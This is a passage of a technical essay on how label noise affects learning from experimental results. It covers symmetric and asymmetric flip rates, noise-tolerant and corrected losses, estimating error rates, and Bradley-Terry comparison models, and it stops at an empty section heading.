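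Noisy labels can also do harm when a learner adds them to better ones. Suppose a dataset has 1,000 labels with a flip rate of 5%, which are worth 810 clean ones. Adding 3,000 labels with a flip rate of 45% and counting every disagreement equally would reduce the set's value to about 360 clean labels, because the new labels add much random variation and little signal. If the learner instead weights each label by its signal factor, the combined set is worth 840 clean labels, so the 3,000 noisy labels add as much as 30 clean ones.

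### Repeating an experiment or testing a new idea

A team with a fixed budget can test more ideas or repeat experiments to get more reliable labels. Suppose the flip rate is 30% and the team has the budget for three more runs, where a run is one complete comparison of two methods.

If a team runs the same comparison three times, with a 30% chance of error each time, and records the majority verdict, the label is wrong when at least two of the runs are wrong. The chance of that is 3 × 0.3² × 0.7 + 0.3³, or 21.6%. The signal factor rises from 0.4 to 0.568, so the label is worth 0.568², or 0.32, of a clean one. If the team instead tests three different pairs once each, it gets three labels worth 0.16 each, or 0.48 in total. For training a learner, these three labels are worth about 50% more than the one majority label.

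This assumes that a new comparison costs no more than a repeat, but someone has to write the code for a new idea and make it work. van Rooyen and Williamson's 2015 paper offers a rule for choosing between datasets of different quality, which is to buy first from the source with the lowest cost multiplied by the square of its noise factor. With symmetric noise, that amounts to the lowest cost per clean label's worth. If setting up a new comparison costs *c* times as much as one run, a single-run label costs *c* + 1 and a three-run label costs *c* + 3. The two are equally good value when

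0.16 / (*c* + 1) = 0.32 / (*c* + 3),

which gives a *c* of about 1. Repetition is the better buy once setting up an idea costs more than running it.

The break-even point depends on the flip rate. At 20%, three repeats are worthwhile only if the set-up takes as many resources as at least 1.7 runs. At 10%, the threshold rises to 4.1 runs, because repeats improve labels less when they are already accurate. As the flip rate approaches 50%, the threshold falls to 0.6 runs. The same paper's lower bound suggests ranking datasets by the unsquared signal factor, which would raise the break-even point at 30% to nearly four runs. The squared factor fits this problem better because it appears in the proofs for this kind of prediction.

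A run costs about $160, based on the average cost in Wang and colleagues' records. Repeating some runs makes sense if an engineer spends a day setting up each new idea, because the set-up probably costs more than another run. If an AI agent can write the code for a few dollars, it makes more sense to test new ideas than to repeat runs.

If the noise follows a bell curve, averaging the scores of three repeated runs reduces a flip rate of 30% to 18%, while a majority vote, which discards the size of each difference, reduces it to 21.6%. Under the same assumption, averaging lowers the break-even point to about a third of a run. Both calculations overstate the value of repeats that share the same tuned settings, whereas a new comparison usually brings new settings.

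### Training methods that random errors can defeat

The guarantees above apply to a learner that finds the rule contradicted by the fewest results. For many kinds of rule, nobody knows an efficient way to find that rule. Angluin and Laird proved that the search is NP-complete even for simple checklists, which predict success only if an idea has every feature on the list. This means the search probably takes an impractical amount of computing in the worst case.

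They found a way round this for checklists by testing one item at a time. If an item is necessary, every idea that lacks it must fail, so any such idea labelled "worked" has a wrong label. The learner drops an item if the share of ideas lacking it that are labelled "worked" is clearly higher than the flip rate. For other rules, an efficient method may need more data. Wang, Zarifis and co-authors studied rules based on weighted sums of features, in the case where no example lies close to the dividing line between the two answers. In principle the number of labels need only grow with 1/ε, but they give evidence that efficient algorithms need it to grow with 1/ε². A learner could therefore need the larger number even when one of its rules is perfect.

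In practice, most training methods replace the count of disagreements with a loss, a penalty that changes smoothly with the model's score for each answer. A common choice is logistic loss, which is convex, meaning that its curve bends upwards everywhere. This makes the best weights of a weighted sum easy to find. But Long and Servedio proved in 2010 that random errors can make a whole family of convex losses fail. *Learning with Symmetric Label Noise* (van Rooyen, Menon and Williamson, 2015) describes their result as showing that, on some problems a weighted sum can solve perfectly, any amount of symmetric noise makes these losses lead to a rule no better than guessing.

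Their counterexample uses only three kinds of example and two features. In the version below, A is always the better method, and the rule predicts A when the weighted sum of the features is positive.

| Share of pairs | First feature | Second feature |
|---|---|---|
| 25% | 1 | 0 |
| 25% | 0.02 | 0.10 |
| 50% | 0.02 | −0.02 |

A rule that uses only the first feature gets every pair right, and training with logistic loss on clean labels leads to that rule. If 10% of the labels are wrong, the loss is lowest at weights of about 2.5 and 9.3. The third kind of pair then gets a score of −0.14, so the new rule picks the wrong winner in half of all pairs. More data would not help, because these weights already minimize the loss.

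A large weight on the first feature makes the model very confident about the first kind of pair. Logistic loss penalizes confident predictions heavily when the label is wrong, so training keeps that weight small. In the other pairs, the first feature is only 0.02, so a small weight on it contributes almost nothing and the second feature determines the prediction. The second feature's weight ends up positive because its value is much larger in the second kind of pair than in the third.

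Other losses avoid this. Ghosh, Manwani and Sastry (2014), in *Making Risk Minimization Tolerant to Label Noise*, show that a loss is safe if the penalty for a score when the label is A and the penalty for the same score when the label is B always add up to the same constant, *C*. If the penalty with the right label is *L*, the average penalty with noisy labels is

(1−η)*L* + η(*C*−*L*) = (1−2η)*L* + η*C*.

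When the penalty counts disagreements, noise multiplies every rule's average penalty by the signal factor and adds the same amount to each, so the best rule stays the best. The same is true of some smooth losses, such as the sigmoid loss, which levels off for very wrong answers, but not of the standard convex losses. Because the sigmoid loss is not convex, training with it may get stuck on a poor rule.

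van Rooyen and colleagues found a convex loss with the same property, which they call the unhinged loss. It keeps rewarding confidence in the right answer without limit, so the rewards from correct labels can offset the heavy charges from wrong ones. Some other constraint then has to keep the weights from growing forever. In *An Average Classification Algorithm*, van Rooyen, Menon and Williamson (2015) show that for weighted sums, this loss leads to a very simple method, which is to average the features of the examples, reversing their signs when the label is B. In the three-pair problem, clean labels give average weights of 0.265 and 0.015. With 10% of labels wrong, both weights shrink to 0.8 times their size, and the rule still gets every pair right. This immunity means only that noise doesn't change the rule that the method would eventually reach. If simple averaging works badly on clean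 labels, it will work just as badly on noisy ones.

Long and Servedio's result also matters less for more flexible models. Random errors below 50% never change which answer is more likely for a given description, so a model that can accurately represent the probability of each answer will learn the right answers with logistic loss, given enough labels. A fine-tuned language model comes far closer to representing these probabilities than a weighted sum of two features does. But flexibility raises the effective dimension, so a flexible model may need more labels than a simpler model with a noise-tolerant loss.

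## When false successes and false failures are not equally common

The multiplier 1/(1−2η)² assumes that good and bad ideas are equally likely to get the wrong label. Verdicts on single ideas rarely meet that condition. If false successes and false failures occur at different rates, but each rate is the same for every idea, a learner can still rank ideas correctly and just needs more data. Its yes-or-no decisions about which ideas will work go wrong but can be corrected. The problem is more serious when the error rates depend on the idea.

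### Why good ideas get the wrong label more often

A good idea can fail its test for several reasons. Suppose serious bugs cause 15% of tests of good ideas to fail, poor settings cause 20% of the rest to fail, and unlucky seeds cause 12% of the remainder to fail. A good idea then passes 0.85 × 0.80 × 0.88, or about 60%, of the time, so the false-failure rate *b* is about 40%. A bad idea passes only through a lucky run, and a sensible threshold for success might keep the false-success rate *a* to 5%.

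These figures are invented, but the simulations by Bouthillier and colleagues had even more unequal error rates, 10% for false successes and 75% for false failures.

Reporting only the best of five runs has the opposite effect. It raises *a* from 5% to 23% but lowers *b* only from 40% to 32%, because all five runs share any bug or poor settings.

### What happens to the ranking and to the decision

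Let *p* be the true chance that an idea with a given description is good, and *q* the chance that its experiment gets the label "worked". An idea can get that label by being good and passing, with probability *p*(1−*b*), or by being bad and passing anyway, with probability (1−*p*)*a*. Adding the two gives

*q* = *a* + *J*·*p*, where *J* = 1 − *a* − *b*.

The signal factor *J* equals 1−2η when both error rates are η. With *a* = 0.05 and *b* = 0.40, *J* is 0.55. Ideas that are certain to be bad are then recorded as successes 5% of the time, and ideas that are certain to be good are recorded as successes 60% of the time.

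As long as *J* is positive, *q* rises whenever *p* does, so ranking ideas by their recorded chances gives the same order as ranking them by their true chances. Blanchard, Flaska and colleagues prove an equivalent result in *Classification with Asymmetric Label Noise* (2016), that every cut-off on a list ranked from clean data matches some cut-off on a list ranked from noisy data. A laboratory that can run only ten experiments and picks the ten top-ranked ideas doesn't need to know *a* or *b*.

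The learner does need more data, because two groups of ideas whose true chances of success differ by 10 points differ by only 5.5 points in the records. By the same reasoning as for symmetric noise, the number of labels needed grows roughly as 1/*J*², which here means 3.3 times as many. At the error rates in Bouthillier and colleagues' simulations, *J* is 0.15 and the learner needs about 44 times as many.

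Go/no-go decisions suffer in a different way. A learner that looks for the rule contradicted by the fewest labels will predict success when *q* is above 0.5. Solving 0.05 + 0.55*p* = 0.5 gives a *p* of 0.82, so this learner turns down every idea whose true chance is below about 82%, including ideas that are good three times in four. The correct cut is the value of *q* at which *p* is one half,

(1 + *a* − *b*)/2,

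or 0.325 in the example. With the simulated rates of 10% and 75%, even an idea that was certain to be good would have a recorded chance of only 25%. The learner would reject everything, however much data it had.

A laboratory may also want a bar other than 50%. If a success is worth five times what a test costs, any idea with a true chance of success above 20% is worth testing, and the matching cut on *q* is 0.05 + 0.55 × 0.2, or 0.16. Even symmetric noise moves the cut for a bar like this, because it pulls every chance towards 50%. With a flip rate of 17%, a true chance of 20% becomes a recorded chance of 30%. *Learning from Binary Labels with Instance-Dependent Corruption* (Menon, van Rooyen and Natarajan, 2016) shows that 50% is the only bar that symmetric noise does not move.

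### When few ideas are good

The reliability of a recorded success also depends on what share of the ideas are good. Suppose 100 of 1,000 ideas are good. At the rates above, 60 of the good ideas and 45 of the 900 bad ones pass, so only 57% of the 105 recorded successes are real. The results are wrong for 40 good ideas and 45 bad ones, an overall error rate of 8.5%.

Symmetric noise with the same overall rate looks quite different:

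| With 10% of ideas good | *a* = 5%, *b* = 40% | Symmetric, 8.5% |
|---|---|---|
| Share of all ideas labelled "worked" | 10.5% | 16.8% |
| Recorded successes that are real | 57% | 54% |
| Good ideas labelled "failed" | 40% | 8.5% |
| Recorded failures that are really good ideas | 4.5% | 1.0% |
| Signal factor | 0.55 | 0.83 |
| True chance at which the recorded chance reaches 50% | 82% | 50% |
| Labels needed to measure a small difference in true chance, relative to clean labels | 3.5 times | 2.3 times |

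A recorded success is about equally strong evidence of a good idea in both columns, but the lopsided experiments miss nearly five times as many good ideas. The overall error rate alone would not show this difference.

The last row is the variance of the labels, *q*(1−*q*), divided by *J*² and then by the variance of clean labels, *p*(1−*p*). This ratio exceeds 1/*J*² in both columns. When successes are rare, clean labels hardly vary, and false successes add much more variation. The effect grows quickly as good ideas get scarcer. If only 1% of ideas were good, 11% of recorded successes would be real, and a learner would need more than 17 times as many lopsided labels as clean ones.

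If half the ideas were good, 92% of recorded successes would be real, but the overall error rate would rise to 22.5% because there would be more good ideas to mistakenly record as failures. So a team that starts testing a careful shortlist instead of raw suggestions changes both figures, even if its experiments stay the same. It is better to measure and report the rates *a* and *b*, since they describe the experiment itself.

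### Correcting for error rates that are known

Natarajan, Dhillon and colleagues, in *Learning with Noisy Labels*, give two ways to repair the decision. One of them changes the penalties, and generalizes the correction for symmetric noise described earlier. Write *L*(worked) for the penalty a prediction would receive if the true verdict were "worked", and *L*(failed) for the penalty if it were "failed". The corrected penalties are

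- for an idea labelled "worked": [(1−*a*)·*L*(worked) − *b*·*L*(failed)] / *J*
- for an idea labelled "failed": [(1−*b*)·*L*(failed) − *a*·*L*(worked)] / *J*

If the ordinary penalty is 1 for a mistake and 0 otherwise, the example rates give these charges, where a negative number is a credit:

| Label | Learner predicted "will work" | Learner predicted "will fail" |
|---|---|---|
| "Worked" | −0.73 | 1.73 |
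| "Failed" | 1.09 | −0.09 |

As with symmetric noise, the average charge equals the charge with clean labels. If the learner expects a good idea to work, the credit of 0.73 in 60% of cases cancels the charge of 1.09 in the other 40%, so the average is 0. If it expects the idea to fail, the average is 0.6 × 1.73 − 0.4 × 0.09, or 1.

The correction again adds variance. Changing a prediction now changes the penalty by 2.45 when the label is "worked" and by 1.18 when it is "failed", compared with 1 for clean labels. When one of the rules is perfect, van Rooyen and Williamson bound the factor by which the data must increase by ((1+|*a*−*b*|)/*J*)², or 6.0 here. Their bound assumes the larger change for every label. The squared change averages about 4.2 for good ideas and 1.6 for bad ones, so a learner whose examples are mostly bad ideas should need much less than 6 times the data.

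The corrected logistic loss is still convex, so training with it is no harder than before. Some other common losses, such as the hinge loss used in support vector machines, stop being convex when corrected. On a synthetic dataset, Natarajan and colleagues reached over 88% accuracy with 40% of the labels corrupted. But they corrupted those labels themselves, so the errors matched the theory's assumptions exactly.

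The other fix is to weight the two kinds of mistake differently. The penalty is 0.675 for rejecting an idea labelled "worked" and 0.325 for accepting one labelled "failed". Natarajan and colleagues prove that the average weighted penalty then equals *J*/2 times the true error rate plus a constant, so the rule with the lowest average penalty also makes the fewest true mistakes. A recorded success counts about twice as much as a recorded failure, which makes sense if bad ideas seldom pass and good ones often fail.

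Training can also stay unchanged, as in *Learning from Noisy Labels with No Change to the Training Process*. For "worked" and "failed", the simplest version is to train on the noisy labels, predict *q*, and accept every idea for which the prediction is above 0.325. The predictions then have to be accurate around 0.325, and it is not enough for them to be on the right side of 0.5.

All these corrections depend on the error rates the team assumes. If the true *b* is 40% and the team assumes 30%, it sets the cut at 0.375 and accepts ideas whose true chance of success is above 59%, which is still far better than the 82% it would get with no correction. But Van Rooyen and Williamson warn that a wrong correction can make the worse of two decision rules look like the better one.

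### Estimating the rates from the labels alone

*Peer Loss Functions* (2019) describes the need to know error rates as the bottleneck in using such corrections, and proposes a loss that doesn't require those rates. The more common approach is to estimate the rates from the noisy labels.

Since *q* = *a* + *J*·*p* and *p* lies between 0 and 1, *q* always lies between *a* and 1−*b*. *Classification with Noisy Labels by Importance Reweighting* (Liu and Tao, 2014) uses these limits to estimate *a* and *b*. A team trains a model to predict the recorded labels, then takes the lowest predicted chance of success as its estimate of *a* and 1 minus the highest as its estimate of *b*. If the predicted chances range from 5% to 60%, the estimates are 5% for *a* and 40% for *b*.

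The true rates might be lower than these estimates. For the estimates to be right, some ideas must be certain to fail and others certain to work, or at least come as close to certainty as you like. Blanchard and colleagues call their version of this condition mutual irreducibility. It means that you can't reproduce the population of good ideas by mixing some share of the bad ones with something else, or reproduce the bad ones from the good ones in the same way. The condition holds if some descriptions occur only among good ideas and others only among bad ones. They also require *a* + *b* to be below 1. Without this requirement, swapping the meanings of "worked" and "failed" would explain the data equally well.

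I doubt that research ideas meet the condition at the top end.

No description of a new method makes success certain. Suppose the most promising ideas have a true chance of success of 80%. Their recorded chance is then 0.05 + 0.55 × 0.8, or 49%, so the team will estimate *b* at 51% instead of 40%. It will then set the cut at 0.27 and accept ideas with a true chance as low as 40%. More data won't help, because the estimation method counts the real uncertainty about the best ideas as label noise. Blanchard and colleagues show that, in general, the method picks the explanation with the most noise among all those that fit the labels.

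Even when the condition holds, near-certain ideas may be too rare to help much. Reeve and Kabán (2019) prove in *Classification with unknown class-conditional label noise on non-compact feature spaces* that learning is then slower. For one choice of their parameters, halving the excess error takes 5.7 times as many labels when near-certain ideas are common enough, and 8 times as many when they are rarer.

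A team can get round this by making its own certain cases. Im and Grigas (2023), in *Binary Classification with Instance and Label Dependent Label Noise*, call an example whose true label is certain an anchor point. The renamed baselines and well-reproduced improvements suggested earlier for measuring *a* and *b* are anchor points, or nearly so. Van Rooyen and Williamson describe another option, which is to train one version of the learner for each plausible pair of rates and keep the one that best predicts a small set of reliable verdicts.

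### When the chance of error depends on the idea

So far we have assumed that every good idea has the same chance of failing its test. In practice, a new training algorithm that takes a month to implement is more likely to have a bug than a one-line change. The relation between true and recorded chances still holds for each idea, but *a*, *b* and *J* now vary from idea to idea.

An imbalance between false successes and false failures is sometimes harmless. If each idea has its own flip rate, the same in both directions and below one half, *q* is above 0.5 exactly when *p* is. Menon and colleagues prove that a learner that gets close to the best possible decisions on the noisy labels also gets close on the true verdicts, provided its rules are flexible enough. Ghosh and colleagues had earlier shown that learners using smooth losses such as the sigmoid can also tolerate such errors, if some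 rule gets every true verdict right.

The ranking goes wrong more easily. An idea with a true chance of 90% and a flip rate of 40% has a recorded chance of 58%. One with a true chance of 70% and a flip rate of 5% has a recorded chance of 68%, so the learner will wrongly rank it first, even though the decisions on both ideas are right. When false successes and false failures have different rates but those rates are the same for every idea, the ranking is right and the decisions can be wrong.

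Menon and colleagues also identify conditions under which the errors leave the ranking unchanged. The error rates must depend only on an idea's place in the true ranking. They must be highest for ideas whose true chance is near 50% and must not rise towards either end, and the gap *b* − *a* must not grow as ideas get better. Errors caused by close calls might meet these conditions. In a test with handwritten digits, the researchers flipped 45% of the labels, mostly on hard-to-distinguish examples. An algorithm that assumes only that the chance rises with the score still got 81% right, compared with 69% for a standard linear method.

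Bugs don't fit it, because how hard an idea is to implement has little to do with whether it is good. Suppose half of all ideas are simple and half are hard to implement:

| | Simple ideas | Hard ideas |
|---|---|---|
| True chance of being good | 30% | 60% |
| False-success rate | 5% | 5% |
| False-failure rate | 20% | 70% |
| Signal factor | 0.75 | 0.25 |
| Recorded chance of success | 27.5% | 20% |

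Hard ideas are twice as likely to be good, yet they succeed less often in the records. They would have to be three times as likely to be good to have the same recorded success rate, because their signal factor is a third as large. With 100 results of each kind, a learner has about an 11% chance of ranking the two kinds correctly, through sampling luck. With 1,000 of each, that chance falls below 1 in 10,000, so more data makes the learner more confident in wrongly ranking hard ideas lower.

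The usual correction raises the learner's error rate from 45% to 65%. Without it, the learner would reject every idea. With it, the cut is about 0.26, because the average false-failure rate across all good ideas is 53%, and the learner accepts the simple ideas and rejects the hard ones. The best possible judge does the opposite and is wrong 35% of the time.

### The error floor

The error floor is the excess error that remains no matter how many labels the learner gets. In this example, it is 10 percentage points for the uncorrected learner and 30 for the learner with the average correction.

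A better algorithm can't remove the floor in general, because different causes can produce identical labels. A recorded chance of 20% for hard ideas fits both a true chance of 60% with a false-failure rate of 70% and a true chance of 20% with a false-failure rate of 20%. The learner should accept these ideas in the first case and reject them in the second, but it can't tell the cases apart from the labels. The lowest excess error it can guarantee on hard ideas is 15 points, which it gets in either case by accepting a quarter of them at random.

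Im and Grigas prove a general version. If the error rates can vary freely with the idea, no learner can guarantee an excess error below some constant multiple of the average noise rate, even with anchor points. They also prove that, with unlimited data, a learner that ignores the noise has an excess error of at most three times the largest value of *a* + *b* for any idea. That limit would be reassuring if *a* + *b* never exceeded 2 or 3%, but for hard ideas in the example the sum is 75%. The limit is then at least 225%, which is uninformative because excess error can't exceed 100%.

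Zhu, Gangrade and colleagues (2024), in *Label Noise*, locate the floor more precisely. They measure how much signal survives for each idea by the ratio

(*q* − ½) / (*p* − ½),

and count it as zero if *q* and *p* fall on opposite sides of one half. For simple ideas in the example the ratio is 1.1, and for hard ones it is zero. If a share ε of ideas may have little or no signal, no learner can guarantee an excess error below ε/2, plus a term that shrinks as data accumulates. Ignoring the noise and counting disagreements guarantees at most ε, plus a similar term. So the simplest method is within a factor of two of the best possible floor, and with it the researchers achieved state-of-the-art results on a set of images with noisy labels.

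This result is consistent with correcting the cut, because Zhu and colleagues consider learners that know nothing about how the errors arise. With constant rates of 5% and 40%, every idea with a true chance between 50% and 82% has zero signal by this measure, and a learner that ignores the noise gets all those decisions wrong. The correction works because the learner knows that the rates are the same for every idea. Where the rates vary, *Understanding Instance-Level Label Noise* (2021) points out that a correction needs the rates for each example, not just an average.

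The practical way to lower the floor for research ideas is to get some reliable results on the kinds of idea for which experiments are most likely to be wrong. If a team implemented 100 hard ideas carefully enough to trust the results, it could estimate their true 60% chance of success to within about 10 points. The same precision would take nearly 1,100 ordinary results, and the team would also have to know the false-failure rate for hard ideas, which it can't learn from those results.

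## Learning from comparisons between ideas

When an experiment compares two ideas, the worse one wins by luck far more often if they are close in quality. The Bradley-Terry model, the usual way to describe this, gives each idea a score and computes the chance of each result from the difference between the two scores. Fang, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Recent advances in the Bradley–Terry model*, trace it to Ernst Zermelo in 1929, with a later formulation by Bradley and Terry in 1952. Statisticians use it to rank sports teams, and developers of language models use it to learn which answers people prefer.

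### The model and its likelihood

If idea A has score *u*_A and idea B has score *u*_B, the model sets

P(A beats B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(*u*_A − *u*_B)).

The right-hand side is the logistic function of the gap between the scores. Each extra unit of gap multiplies the better idea's odds of winning by about 2.7. With no gap, each idea wins half the time. With a gap of 1, the better idea wins 73% of the time, and with a gap of 4 it wins 98%. The flip rate is the remaining percentage, so it falls from 50% to 27% to 2%.

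The Bradley-Terry formula gives almost the same curve as the gap formula used earlier for noisy runs. Sun, Shen and Ton (2024) point out in *Rethinking Bradley-Terry Models in Preference-Based Reward Modeling* that the bell-curve formula follows if each contestant's performance varies normally, and the Bradley-Terry formula follows if it varies according to a slightly lopsided curve called the Gumbel distribution. After rescaling, the probabilities from the two formulas differ by at most about one percentage point. A Bradley-Terry gap of 1.2 corresponds to a true difference of one standard deviation of a single run, so the average published improvement that Bouthillier and colleagues measured, about two standard deviations, corresponds to a gap of about 2.4.

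To fit the model, a program looks for the scores under which the recorded results were most probable. It maximizes the log-likelihood, which adds up one term for each comparison:

Σ log [1 / (1 + e^−(*u*_winner − *u*_loser))].

The formula uses only the differences between scores, so adding 10 to every score changes nothing, and statisticians usually fix the average score at zero. The best-fitting scores can also be infinite, because raising the score of an idea that won its only comparison always makes that result more probable. Han, Luo and Xu (2026), in *Bradley-Terry model under general comparison graphs*, cite a 1957 result that finite best-fitting scores exist only if a chain of wins leads from every idea to every other. Otherwise the fit needs a penalty on large scores.

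In this model, each pair has its own flip rate, which is the same whichever idea is better. Menon and colleagues' proof therefore implies that a flexible learner can still find the better idea.

### Which pairs are informative

Two standard results seem to contradict each other. A comparison gives the most information about the size of the gap between two ideas when the gap is small, yet those pairs also take the most comparisons to tell which idea is better.

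The information one comparison gives about the gap between two ideas is *P*(1−*P*), where *P* is the better idea's chance of winning. It is highest, at 0.25, when the ideas are equally good, and falls to 0.018 at a gap of 4. After *n* comparisons of the same pair, the estimated gap has a standard error of about 1/√(*nP*(1−*P*)). With 100 comparisons, the standard error is about 0.2 for a close pair and 0.75 for a pair 4 apart.

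But whether an error of 0.2 is small enough depends on the true gap. If the gap is also 0.2, the estimate will often have the wrong sign, whereas an error of 0.75 hardly matters when the gap is 4. Finding the order requires an error smaller than the gap, which for close pairs takes on the order of 1/(*P*−½)² comparisons. Since the flip rate η is 1−*P*, this is the earlier multiplier 1/(1−2η)² up to a constant factor.

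| True gap | Better idea wins | Comparisons for a 95% chance that the majority is right | Comparisons to measure the gap to within 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 55% | 270 | 62 |
| 0.5 | 62% | 43 | 65 |
| 1 | 73% | 11 | 78 |
| 2 | 88% | 3 | 150 |
| 4 | 98% | 1 | 870 |

A team that only wants to choose the better of two ideas can stop early when the pair is lopsided. A near-tie may not be worth 270 comparisons, because the two ideas are almost equally good and choosing the wrong one does little harm. A team that wants to know how much better one idea is needs more comparisons for a lopsided pair than for a near-tie.

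### One score per idea

Suppose a laboratory has *K* ideas and gives each its own score. If it picks pairs at random, it needs roughly (*K*/2) ln *K* comparisons to include every idea at least once, or about 3,500 for 1,000 ideas. An idea that is never compared could have any score, so every method needs at least order *K* log *K* random comparisons. As another intuition for this figure, Sun and colleagues note that a standard sorting program needs about as many comparisons even when every answer is correct.

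Han and colleagues report that the ordinary fit already has a proven error bound at this density of comparisons. Their own bound for random pairings puts the largest error in any gap at order √(ln *K* / *m*), plus a term that shrinks faster, where *m* is the smallest expected number of comparisons per idea. Resolving a gap of size δ between any two ideas then takes on the order of *K* log *K* / δ² comparisons, so halving δ quadruples the number needed.

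If most compared ideas are close, the estimated gap between two ideas has a variance of about 8/*m*, where *m* is the number of comparisons per idea. To order two ideas that are 0.5 apart correctly with 95% probability, the model needs about 87 comparisons per idea. That is about 43,000 comparisons for 1,000 ideas, since each comparison involves two. Comparing each of the 499,500 pairs directly 43 times would take 21 million. The model needs far fewer because it can also use idea A's win over C and loss to D to estimate how A would do against B.

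Published research offers far fewer comparisons per idea than this. If no method appeared twice in the 6,000 training pairs of Wen and colleagues, the pairs would contain 12,000 ideas, and the first step alone would require about 56,000 comparisons. Sun and colleagues describe a similar shortage in preference data and contrast it with public chatbot contests, where 130 models took part in 1.7 million comparisons. Research judgment is about untested ideas, and a table of scores has no entry for these, however many comparisons it draws on.

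### Scores computed from features

A learner can score untested ideas by computing each score from the idea's description. In the simplest version, the score is a weighted sum of *d* numerical features of the description. The gap between the scores of ideas A and B is then the weighted sum of the differences between their features, and the learner can fit the weights by ordinary logistic regression on those differences. It estimates *d* weights instead of *K* scores, so the number of results it needs grows with *d* rather than with the number of ideas.

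Zhu, Jordan and Jiao (2023), in *Principled Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback from Pairwise or K-wise Comparisons*, extend an earlier bound by Shah and colleagues from separate scores to this case. After *n* comparisons, the average squared error in the predicted gaps on the compared pairs is at most of order

*d* / (γ²*n*), where γ = 1/(2 + e^*M* + e^−*M*).

Here *M* is the largest score the model allows, and γ is the information *P*(1−*P*) in a comparison with a gap of *M*. The bound grows exponentially with *M*. The factor 1/γ² is about 90 when *M* is 2, 3,200 when *M* is 4, and nearly 9 million when *M* is 8.

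This happens because the logistic curve flattens at large gaps. A gap of 8 and a gap of 9 both mean the better idea wins more than 99.9% of the time, so a learner would need an enormous number of comparisons to tell the two gaps apart. This worst case assumes that every comparison might be that uninformative and that the learner needs to know the size of every gap.

Both assumptions can fail, and later work makes use of each case. *Finite-sample performance of the maximum likelihood estimator in logistic regression* (Chardon, Lerasle and Mourtada, 2024) compares the exponential bound with bounds for features that follow a bell curve, where the number of comparisons needed grows only as a power of the range. With such features, some pairs are always close, and these provide the information that lopsided pairs lack. If we assume only that the features lack extreme values, some exponential dependence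 is unavoidable. For example, suppose one yes-or-no feature adds 8 to the score and every compared pair differs on it. The lower-scoring idea wins about once in 3,000 comparisons, and the learner can't estimate the feature's weight until it has seen several of these upsets.

Which idea the learner picks depends only on the direction of the weights, meaning their sizes relative to each other, because doubling every weight doubles every gap without reversing any. Chen and Mazumdar (2026), in *Minimax Optimal Estimator and Improved Error Rate for the MLE*, study features that follow a bell curve, where the gaps have a standard deviation of *R*. Earlier work had established that the smallest error any method can guarantee for the direction is of order √(*d*/(*nR*)). Chen and Mazumdar prove that for the weights' overall scale it is of order √(*R*³/*n*). Doubling the typical gap therefore halves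 the number of results needed to find the direction but multiplies the number needed to find the scale by eight.

Standard large-sample theory predicts that with 50 features, 1,000 comparisons and *R* equal to 2, the learner would choose the truly worse idea in about 9% of new pairs. With 4,000 comparisons, that falls to about 4.5%. Halving the error takes four times the data because most mistakes are on close pairs, where the labels are nearly random. In the same example, the ordinary fit would overstate every gap by around 10%, according to a formula that Chen and Mazumdar prove for large samples with many features and check by simulation.

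A learner that chooses its own comparisons has another way to avoid needing exponentially many of them. Chen, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Avoiding exp(R_max) scaling in RLHF through Preference-based Exploration*, consider a language model that improves by having people compare its answers. If a strong model's answers are always compared with a weak model's, the strong model nearly always wins and learns little. Their method periodically replaces the opponent with the latest improved model, which keeps the contests close. They prove that it needs on the order of *dR*⁷/ε² comparisons, where *R* is now the range of scores and ε is the acceptable shortfall in score. *Data-dependent Exploration for Online Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) describes later work that also targets win rates instead of scores to avoid exponential growth.

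The proofs suggest an improvement only for extreme ranges because, ignoring constants, *R*⁷ is larger than e^*R* for every range between about 2 and 21. The proof also assumes that win probabilities are a weighted sum of features, which is only approximately true of a logistic curve. The advice still worked in a small test, where training a model for another round on comparisons between its own answers raised its win rate against the original model from 87% to 91%. Training on comparisons with the original model's answers raised it to 89%.

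A comparison carries exponentially less information as the gap between two ideas grows, but this is a minor concern for machine-learning experiments. At a gap of 2.4, the average published improvement on Bouthillier and colleagues' scale, a comparison carries 31% as much information as one between equally good ideas. The loss becomes a serious problem only if researchers test good ideas mainly against very poor ones.

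### Which ideas meet each other

The pattern of comparisons matters as well as their number. Statisticians draw it as a graph with a point for each idea and a line between any two that have been compared. The data determine the scores only if the graph is connected, a basic condition that Li, Shrotriya and Rinaldo (2021) restate in *ℓ∞-Bounds of the MLE in the BTL Model under General Comparison Graphs*.

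Pairs drawn only from within papers don't meet this condition. Suppose one paper finds that A beats B and another finds that C beats D. The likelihood depends only on the gaps *u*_A − *u*_B and *u*_C − *u*_D. Adding 10 to the scores of both C and D leaves the probability of every recorded result unchanged, so the data can't show whether A is better than C.

Shared features can link results from separate papers, because the same weights apply in every paper. If methods with fewer settings to tune tend to win across a hundred papers, the learner can give that feature a weight and apply it to any new pair. But a feature cancels out if it is always the same for both methods in a pair. Both methods usually address the same goal, so the learner can't tell from within-paper results whether work on jailbreaks succeeds more often than work on optimizers. This doesn't matter when the learner only has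 to choose between two methods for one goal, but it matters a great deal when a laboratory wants to divide its budget between goals.

Sun and colleagues study the equivalent question for language models, where most datasets compare only answers to the same prompt. They find no inherent advantage in this restriction and argue that comparing answers to different prompts can work better. The parallel with papers is imperfect because results from different papers also reflect different experimental set-ups.

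Even in a connected graph, some gaps are much harder to estimate than others. Han and colleagues treat the graph as an electrical circuit in which the comparisons are equal resistors. The error in the estimated gap between two ideas then depends mainly on the resistance between them. Ten direct comparisons of a close pair give a standard error of 0.63. If the ideas are instead connected by a chain of five links, with ten comparisons per link, the resistances add up and the standard error is 1.41, even though the chain uses 50 comparisons.

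For widely separated ideas, a chain of comparisons through intermediate ideas can work better than direct comparisons. The exponential in the bound by Li and colleagues depends on the largest gap between ideas that were compared, not the largest gap overall. Suppose two ideas are 8 apart. A chain of four links with gaps of 2 measures the distance about 20 times as efficiently as the same total number of direct comparisons, because nearly all the direct comparisons would have the same winner.

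Pukdee, Balcan and Ravikumar (2026), in *What Does Preference Learning Recover from Pairwise Comparison Data?*, extend the notion of connectivity to any kind of scoring rule. Connectivity is low if two rules can agree on all the training pairs and still disagree about the ideas in the test. They trained scoring rules on 10,000 pairs from each of four collections of human preferences and tested them all on one of the four, UltraFeedback. Training on UltraFeedback itself gave 82.2% accuracy. Training on SHP gave 78.4%, compared with 74.0% for HH-RLHF, although SHP produced smaller gaps. SHP's connectivity to the test was 4.6 times that of HH-RLHF. Higher connectivity didn't always mean higher accuracy, since PKU-SafeRLHF had the lowest connectivity but did slightly better than HH-RLHF.

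### Recording mistakes on top of close calls

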